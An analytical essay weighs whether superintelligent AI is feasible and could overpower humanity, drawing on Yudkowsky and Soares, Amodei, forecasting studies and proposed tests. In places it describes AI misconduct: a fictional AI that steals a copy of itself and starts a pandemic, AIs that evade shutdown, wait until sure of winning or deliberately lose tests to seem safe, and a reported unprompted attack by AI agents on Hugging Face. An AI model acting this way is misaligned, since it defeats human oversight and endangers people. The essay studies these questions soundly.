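The premise that a superintelligent AI could overpower humanity can be made true by definition. MIRI nearly does this by counting military superiority as part of superintelligence, so an AI that would lose a war against humans would not count as superintelligent.

Others treat the premise as a fixed starting point that could be false but, in their view, needs no defense. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million AI geniuses. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "obviously if it wants to take over it can do that". He referred anyone who needed convincing to Amodei's essay and moved on to other dangers.

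Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, so people can respond to an objection by changing that probability without having to accept or reject the premise outright. He later raised his overall estimate.

Holden Karnofsky thinks superintelligence would be dangerous. But in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes for argument's sake that AIs have only about the same abilities as people, and argues that we would still have a problem. Rejecting the premise that superintelligence is feasible therefore does not answer this argument.

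The same person can treat the two premises differently. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes feasibility a condition but presents the outcome as certain.

### What a definition can't settle

If a superintelligence must by definition be able to defeat us, the overpowering premise cannot be false. But the feasibility premise becomes much harder to establish, because it now requires that people can build something with military superiority as well as exceptional cognitive ability.

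Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that people can build an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a 40% chance that such an AI could overpower humanity. These invented numbers give the same result under either definition:

| What "superintelligence" requires | People can build it | It could overpower us | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive superiority | 80% | 40% | 32% |
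| Cognitive superiority and the ability to defeat humanity | 32% | 100% | 32% |

The definition makes the argument depend entirely on feasibility, but it doesn't make the danger any more likely. Someone who argues for feasibility under one definition and for overpowering under the other wrongly combines the 80% with the 100%.

According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, most people are less scared than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe that anyone can or will build superintelligence. A more demanding definition of superintelligence gives them another reason for doubt.

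In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs points out that Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence in the same book both as smarter than humanity collectively and as better than every human at almost every mental task. The second description is weaker, for the reason Grace gives when she compares individuals with whole societies. Tests that compare AI with individual experts are evidence only about the weaker description.

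*AI can win a conflict against us*, a short introduction to the argument, widens the meaning of "intelligence" to cover any trait that helps in making effective decisions. This makes it easier to argue that intelligence brings power, but it also makes success in mathematics weaker evidence of high intelligence, because charm and political judgement now count too.

A commenter on *The Adolescence of Technology* argued similarly about goals, saying that an AI with no tendency to seek power would not be powerful enough for what its owners want. Another commenter replied that a programming agent might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, and still write the code because its training had shaped it to think about code. The first commenter had also argued that somebody else could then build a more powerful AI that did seek power. That argument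 is better because it is a prediction about what people can build and doesn't depend on what "powerful" means.

### An easy call by an unknown route

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or exactly how it would defeat us. But in a passage quoted in *Book Review*, they write that the outcome for everyone can be "an easy call". They compare it to dropping an ice cube into hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will go, but the ice will melt.

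Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, observes that the obstacles Sable overcomes are also opportunities to stop it. Researchers could investigate when an AI starts thinking in a language they can't read, for example, and biology laboratories could improve their security. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all of this and still defend their claim about the outcome, because Sable's route is only an illustration. In Lakatos's terms, the route is part of the protective belt, which can be revised to preserve the hard core, their claim about the outcome.

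This is reasonable if the outcome doesn't depend on the route. We can be sure the ice will melt because physics covers nearly every arrangement of its molecules, and because people have watched a lot of ice melt. Nobody has a tested theory of conflict with a superintelligence, or has seen such a conflict. Thousands of possible routes also help an AI less if most share an obstacle, such as the need for slow physical experiments.

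Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer that objection by arguing that an AI could replace some experiments with simulations, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainties, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Biologists can partly test these claims by checking how often simulations predict what happens in a cell. Kraus thinks the speed-up could be very large but that inventing self-replicating factories might still be difficult, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

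### Losing to a stronger chess player

The best-known argument for predicting the outcome without the route is the chess comparison that Kaveh criticises, in which we can expect to lose without foreseeing the moves. If the Elo rating of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, were 800 points above its opponent's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, would be

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) ≈ 0.99

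The chess analogy shows that an AI's victory isn't unlikely just because nobody can describe how it would win, but it doesn't show that a conflict with AI would resemble chess. Elo ratings are reliable because they summarise many games played under the same rules, whereas nobody can calculate a rating for humanity in a struggle over the world.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* regards the overpowering premise as the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It criticises their chess analogy because chess players can see the whole board and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. It also shares Kaveh's objection that a rogue AI, unlike a chess player, would start with far fewer resources than its opponents. The physicists and codebreakers whose discoveries helped the Allies win the Second World War did not take power from political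 leaders, who controlled the resources needed to use those discoveries.

Incomplete information by itself gives the weaker side little protection. Poker players can't see one another's cards, yet AI programs have beaten top professionals since 2017. But poker programs, like chess programs, learn from huge numbers of practice games under fixed rules, and an AI couldn't practise taking over the world in this way. The lack of fixed rules and the unequal starting positions are therefore the stronger objections.

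Chess also gives little support to the idea that a superior mind would win through an astonishing trick. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the self-taught program AlphaZero revealed no secret shortcuts or unstoppable attacks. Human players mainly learned from it to advance a pawn at the edge of the board a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns. AlphaZero was still far stronger than any person, so ordinary-looking moves can be enough to win.

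A person can get about even odds against a chess program by running another copy and following its advice. Understanding AI therefore asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than people advised by the second-best. Unlike a chess program, though, a copy of a hostile AI might care which side it helps. Understanding AI expects that people could retrain the copy to defend them, but it also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people can't make AI follow instructions predictably. Both can be true only if an AI defender can be useful without being fully reliable.

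### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This definition doesn't guarantee that the AI could defeat humanity, so he has to argue for that separately. He concludes that it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to.

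He considers the AI's lack of a body the best objection. He replies that the AI could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or build robots, and that people already do a lot for others they have never met.

Amodei partly assumes the feasibility premise. In one essay, he supposes for the sake of argument that powerful AI has a decent chance of arriving within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few, though he acknowledges that progress may be much slower. In another post, he says its arrival depends on scaling laws continuing for another year or two.

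He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about AI's goals. He denies that AI would inevitably, or even probably, seek power at our expense, and says that people who don't build AI underestimate how often neat theoretical stories about it turn out to be wrong. He applies this caution much less to his own claim about takeover, which is also theoretical.

The disagreement about capability is smaller than it appears. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would have no chance against an AI smarter than all of humanity combined. One commenter on Amodei's essay found his choice of 50 million geniuses suspicious, arguing that people might overcome that many, whereas 50 trillion much faster ones would make humanity "a rounding error". Another replied that people would probably have to deal with the smaller number first.

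Amodei has changed his position on slowing AI development. In January he called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, but he thought much stronger measures might become justified given stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, he called on AI companies to slow down. He had allowed for this kind of revision. It doesn't show whether he now thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed, because "a fairly good shot" is not a numerical estimate.

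Harlan Stewart of MIRI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. Stewart thinks developers should have to show that their work won't destroy the world, instead of asking for definitive proof that it will. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* puts the burden on those who warn of the danger, arguing that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The disagreement is partly about what to do while the evidence is weak, and neither standard changes how likely it is that an AI could overpower us.

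### When critics change the standard

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, he said he had realised that chess didn't require thought. Changing the standard was reasonable because Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Dismissing every later success in the same way would have been ad hoc, but in 2023 he said that language models had undermined some of his core beliefs.

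Critics can avoid the suspicion that they keep raising the bar by saying in advance when they will stop. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 76% on the first version of Chollet's ARC test, and 88% with more computing power. A harder version followed three months later, but Chollet had already said that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The new test was consistent with that standard, although the standard doesn't specify how long people should keep looking for such tasks.

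Reason's reviewer accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which they describe as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer argues that if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system becomes an agent that shapes the world, and contrasts this with Google Maps, which can predict traffic but cannot clear it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, that readers may define intelligence differently elsewhere, because "words are just words". They also argue that good prediction sometimes requires steering, since a scientist has to plan experiments. Their definition makes it easier to say that intelligent AI would pursue goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI would achieve them. Stockfish, their own example, steers chess pieces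 very well but has no power over anything else.

The reviewer protects the opposing view in a similar way. He or she claims that language models only predict, and that when companies turn them into agents, traditional, interpretable software sets the goals and does the planning. By this reasoning, nothing an agent achieves can count as steering by the language model. This description of agents is also out of date, because developers now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks.

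### Where 1,072 disagreements begin

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the source of such disputes in 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to April 2025. Two language models separately divided the speakers' arguments into premises and conclusions, and a third compared and combined the results. The models also added unstated premises that the arguments needed.

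This produced 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, of which 82 concerned existential risk. Pairing each of the 26 optimistic conclusions among those 82 with each of the 43 pessimistic ones gave 1,118 pairs. The models classified 1,072 of these as real disagreements and, for each, identified the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another. The table shows how often each type of premise was the source of a disagreement, compared with how common that type was in the arguments.

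| Type of premise | Source of the disagreement | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 27% | 15% |
| Factual: what is or was the case | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional: what a word means | 17% | 4% |
| Moral: what is good or bad | 1% | 15% |

Truong and colleagues found that moral values were almost never the source of disagreement. Definitions were the source nearly five times as often as their share of premises would suggest. In one disagreement, the AI researcher Yann LeCun held that people can control AI through its design, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy held that controlling superintelligence is impossible. Many of the causal disagreements showed the same division between people who see AI as something we design and people who expect it to develop properties nobody planned. The researchers think evidence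 can settle some of these questions but will do little to settle others, such as whether consciousness matters.

The 1,072 disagreements come from only 69 conclusions, so they are not independent. One unusual premise in an optimistic argument could affect up to 43 pairs. The models may also have supplied unstated premises that the speakers would reject, and agreement between models doesn't rule that out. Because the study classifies premises by type instead of subject, it doesn't show how many of the disagreements began with a premise about feasibility or overpowering. The dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, is partly about whether people can give AI safe goals and partly about whether they could stop an AI with bad goals.

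## Observations that would count against the two claims

Evidence can settle a dispute about AI only if at least one side has made a claim that events could contradict. In their most basic form, the two capability claims are compatible with any observation.

### White ravens and element 72

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper pointed out that no observation can refute a bare claim that something exists. However many black ravens we observe, a white one could exist elsewhere. A single white raven would refute the universal claim that all ravens are black, though no number of black ravens could prove it.

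The failure of every machine so far wouldn't refute the claim that some machine could be superintelligent, because perhaps nobody has built the right one yet. Likewise, a failed attempt to take control wouldn't refute the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could do so, because it would show only that this particular AI wasn't capable enough. The claim that no machine will ever surpass us is easier to refute, since a single machine could prove it wrong.

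An existence claim becomes testable when someone says where to look. Around 1920, chemists knew from a gap in the periodic table that element 72 should exist. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that it would resemble zirconium, so Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy searched zirconium minerals and had found it by early 1923. Finding nothing would have counted against Bohr's theory, but the element might still have turned up in other minerals.

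For AI, the addition can be a date ("by 2040"), a method ("by training neural networks like today's") or a resource limit ("with no more than a thousand times today's computing power"). Each of these predictions can fail, but the failure would refute only the combination of claim and addition. A defender could give up the date, for example, and keep the bare claim, as Good's successors did.

Adding a date also changes the claim from what people can build to what they will build, so a ban or a war could make the prediction fail even if people were able to build superintelligence. Forecasters sometimes avoid this problem by assuming that nobody slows the work down. But that assumption gives them another excuse if the prediction fails, because almost any delay can look like the result of somebody's decision to slow down.

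A claim that nobody can refute can still become less likely. Suppose someone is 80% sure that people can build superintelligence, and thinks that if they can, there is a 60% chance they will have done so by 2050. If 2050 arrives without it, and nobody has obstructed the work, the 80% should fall to

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 62%

If this person had given success by 2050 only a 10% chance, the same failure would lower the 80% only to 78%, because a failure is weaker evidence when success was thought unlikely.

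### An observation for each version

For each version of the two claims, the table gives one observation that would make that version less likely, and how a defender could fairly explain the observation if the version were true.

| Claim | Observation that would lower its probability | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is physically possible | Very different methods all stop near the human level, in every field | All the methods learned from human work |
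| People can build it | Progress stalls for decades while computing power and research effort keep growing | Researchers lack one idea |
| Today's methods are enough | Gains stay confined to tasks a computer can check | Developers neglected other tasks |
| It would arrive soon after human-level AI | AI does most AI research, but the research goes no faster | Chips are scarce for a few years |
| It would be orders of magnitude more capable than people | Each new AI brings smaller practical gains than the last | The remaining tasks have low ceilings, like noughts and crosses |
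| AI could do grave damage | Very capable AI is cheap and widespread, and defenders keep pace with attackers | No capable attacker has tried |
| Many AIs could displace people | Institutions that run on AI repeatedly take the work back without much trouble | These AIs had no reason to resist |
| One AI could defeat everyone else | Expert teams with weaker AI keep beating a stronger AI in realistic contests | The rules favour the defenders |
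| It could do so easily, by many routes | Attempts by different routes all fail at the same obstacle | The AI was only slightly superhuman |

The less a claim asserts, the harder it is to undermine. A thirty-year stall in AI progress would be strong evidence against the claim that today's methods are enough to reach superintelligence, but it would hardly count against the claim that superintelligence is physically possible. The stall would also count for much less if investors had lost interest after five years, because a lack of progress is evidence only while people are still trying.

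The strategic contests would be the most useful addition to present evidence, because they bear directly on the overpowering premise and people can repeat them many times. An AI with a little money and computing power could compete against a team of experts who have an older model and control everything else. A single result would be weak evidence, so the organisers should vary how far ahead the AI is and see how often it wins.

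If an AI won 30% of contests with a three-month lead and still only 30% with a two-year lead, extra ability would seem to bring little advantage in that kind of conflict. If it won 90% with the two-year lead, a defender of the overpowering premise could reasonably expect a superintelligence to do better still. The results would depend on how realistic the contest was, and an AI that wanted people to feel safe might lose on purpose.

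### Sceptics and worried experts look for decisive questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to name such observations in advance (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The two groups discussed their disagreement online and in video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many people in this group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

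The sceptics and the worried participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because the sceptics had persuaded them. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

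The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. Asked for the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median sceptic said 90% and the median worried participant said 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond people in all relevant domains, what goals it would have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

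The study counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, as an existential catastrophe. A world in which AI rules and people survive doesn't qualify, although it would satisfy the five-step argument. One participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% partly because they had come to think this kind of takeover was more likely. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore doesn't measure how much the groups disagreed about the overpowering premise.

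### How much an answer would change

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might change people's minds, most of them about events before 2030. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their forecast of catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average out to her present one:

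0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

To measure how informative the question is, the study uses the distance between a new estimate *q* and the old estimate *p*,

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and averages it over the possible answers, again weighted by their chances. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's average is 0.0045. If an infallible oracle told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe, the same measure would give 0.217. The question is therefore worth about 2% of a complete answer, which would put it among the worried group's best.

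Under the averaging rule, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever raise it above 1%.

The table shows the median answers to five questions about what AI can do. Each cell gives the worried group's figure first, then the sceptics'. Because these are medians, they don't have to satisfy the averaging rule exactly.

| Event before 2030 or by the end of it | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
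|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% | 21% / 0.1% |
| The computing power needed for the best results in a major field falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 23% / 0.1% |
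| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 18% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% |

The question about copying and evading shutdown was the best at reducing disagreement. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, but even this question would close only about 5% of the gap. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the two would move further apart, to about 0.2% and 30.5%. If evaluators didn't find them, the worried participant would come down to 19.4%. On average, the gap of 22.7 percentage points would shrink by about one point, mostly because of cases where evaluators don't find the abilities.

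Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and for the worried group, whether three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. People often follow those they trust because they assume new evidence has emerged, but these questions don't identify what that evidence would be.

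The sceptics' other leading questions concerned technology capable of killing everyone, AI interfering in an election on its own, and AI caught seeking power. The worried group cared more about wars between great powers and solutions to the alignment problem. Average US growth of 4% a year until 2030, which often comes up in these debates, would change neither group's median estimate. With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance.

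### The questions that events have answered

Most of the questions stay open until the end of 2030, but the one about mathematics already has an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is on both lists. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two organisations that develop the checking software and its library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion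 late in the argument.

The sceptics had thought this event twice as likely as the worried group had, but neither group expected it to matter much. Going by the median answers, it should bring the groups slightly closer together, because the worried group's estimate would fall a little and the sceptics' would barely move. Participants spent only about ten minutes on this forecast in 2023 and might answer differently now, but their answers suggest that not every spectacular result tests the argument for catastrophe.

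A second question, about disabling a power-seeking AI, may be partly answered. It counts unprompted hacking as a form of power-seeking, and the attack on Hugging Face in summer 2026 appears to qualify. But the question also requires that the developers try to disable or destroy the AI itself, and stopping a test doesn't necessarily meet that condition.

In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. Both forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters were further off. This is a reason to trust the sceptics' dates less, but it isn't evidence about how hard it would be to defeat humanity.

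### Scoring *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* partly so that people could check it. The scenario has AI automating programming early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared the scenario's first year with events and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It repeated the exercise in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and got the figure Todd reports, 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

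| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Investors value a leading company at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead among American companies was 0 to 2 months |
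| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | One index showed about four months, and the real gap may have been larger |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | The project doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI could |

In a model of progress at the scenario's speed, AI completes programming tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time by the end of 2026. That forecast will almost certainly prove too high. METR's November figure was 27 hours, and that is for tasks AI completes only half the time. At METR's latest doubling time, it would take nearly eight more months to reach 120 hours even at that lower success rate, though METR's tasks have become harder since the forecast.

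The project graded its own work, but forecasters who had disagreed with it reached a similar view. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected superhuman programmers to arrive later than the project did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. A year later, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. As evidence came in, several of the scenario's authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, and two of them moved back to earlier dates in early 2026.

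Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that they were never confident the AI 2027 scenario would happen by 2027, so a later date would not by itself refute what they believe. Halstead's forecast in the August update is a more useful test. It gives an 80% chance that by January 2035 the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If 2035 arrives without such an AI, and nobody has slowed development down, the odds favouring this forecast over the view that today's methods will never get that far should fall by a factor of five.

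These successes support the idea that today's methods lead to very capable AI. The top company's short lead counts slightly against the version where one AI outgrows all others. But none of the predictions scored so far test the overpowering premise, because the takeover comes later in the story. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts haven't tested it yet either. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard that shares its name with Aschenbrenner's essays, marks "Superintelligence and decisive advantage, 2030s" as pending.

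### What quiet years show

AI has not taken control from people so far, but this is little evidence against the two claims, because people who accept them also expect AI to be too weak at first. Suppose a worried person thinks that AI had a 0.1% chance of taking over in each of the last ten years, and a sceptic thinks it had none. The worried person would have given ten years without a takeover a 99% probability and the sceptic 100%, so those years hardly favour either view.

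Years without an AI takeover would become informative once AI was much more capable. If someone worried about AI risk gave superintelligence a 10% chance of taking over each year, the probability of twenty years without a takeover would be only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Seeing those twenty years pass would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high. But Bostrom's AI cooperates until it is sure of winning, which makes years without a takeover likely on the worried view too. Someone who holds that view should say beforehand how long the AI would wait and what it would be waiting for.

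A takeover that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this kind of gap in the record an "anthropic shadow". People can look back only on histories that they survived, so counting past extinctions would lead them to underestimate the danger. Survival can still be evidence, however. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, who survives. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the other outcome, but can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

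The shadow is also weaker for loss of control than for extinction. People living under AI rule could record how it happened, as conquered peoples have done, although they might no longer be able to use the lesson. If the loss were gradual, they might not agree that it had happened. They also wouldn't soon know whether it was permanent because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, failing to recover within a limited period doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

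That paper recommends studying the observable steps. Researchers could measure how often defenders detect a specified dangerous behaviour early enough for a response to work, how often they then stop it, and how often an institution recovers after a disruption. If defenders detected 90% of attempts in time and stopped 90% of those, they would stop 81% of all attempts. More trials can improve such an estimate, but it applies to the AI tested, and a much more capable one might get past the same defences every time.

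### One incident, two readings

A small incident is harder to interpret than a year without incidents, because it can support opposite conclusions. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI broke into another company's computers without anyone asking it to, but people noticed, limited the harm and learned from it.

If evaluators found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, some of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would become more worried, because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought. Others would become less worried, because the evaluators would have caught it in time. One thought the two effects might cancel out.

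They were no more consistent about much larger disasters. The study twice included a question about an event in which AI kills at least 10,000 people or does a billion dollars' worth of damage, followed within three years by one about ten times as bad. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, the worried group's median risk of existential catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. When they spent about an hour on it, the figures were 17% and 23%. The disasters now lowered the group's estimate, presumably because some participants expected governments to respond. The sceptics' estimates were higher if the disasters happened, both times.

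People can reduce this freedom by deciding before the next incident which details to record, such as how long the AI operated before anyone noticed, how far it got, and whether a planned defence or luck stopped it. The overpowering premise would become less likely if defenders kept catching AIs sooner, and by planned means, as the AIs became more capable. It would become more likely if each new AI got further before anyone stopped it, even if people had contained every incident so far.
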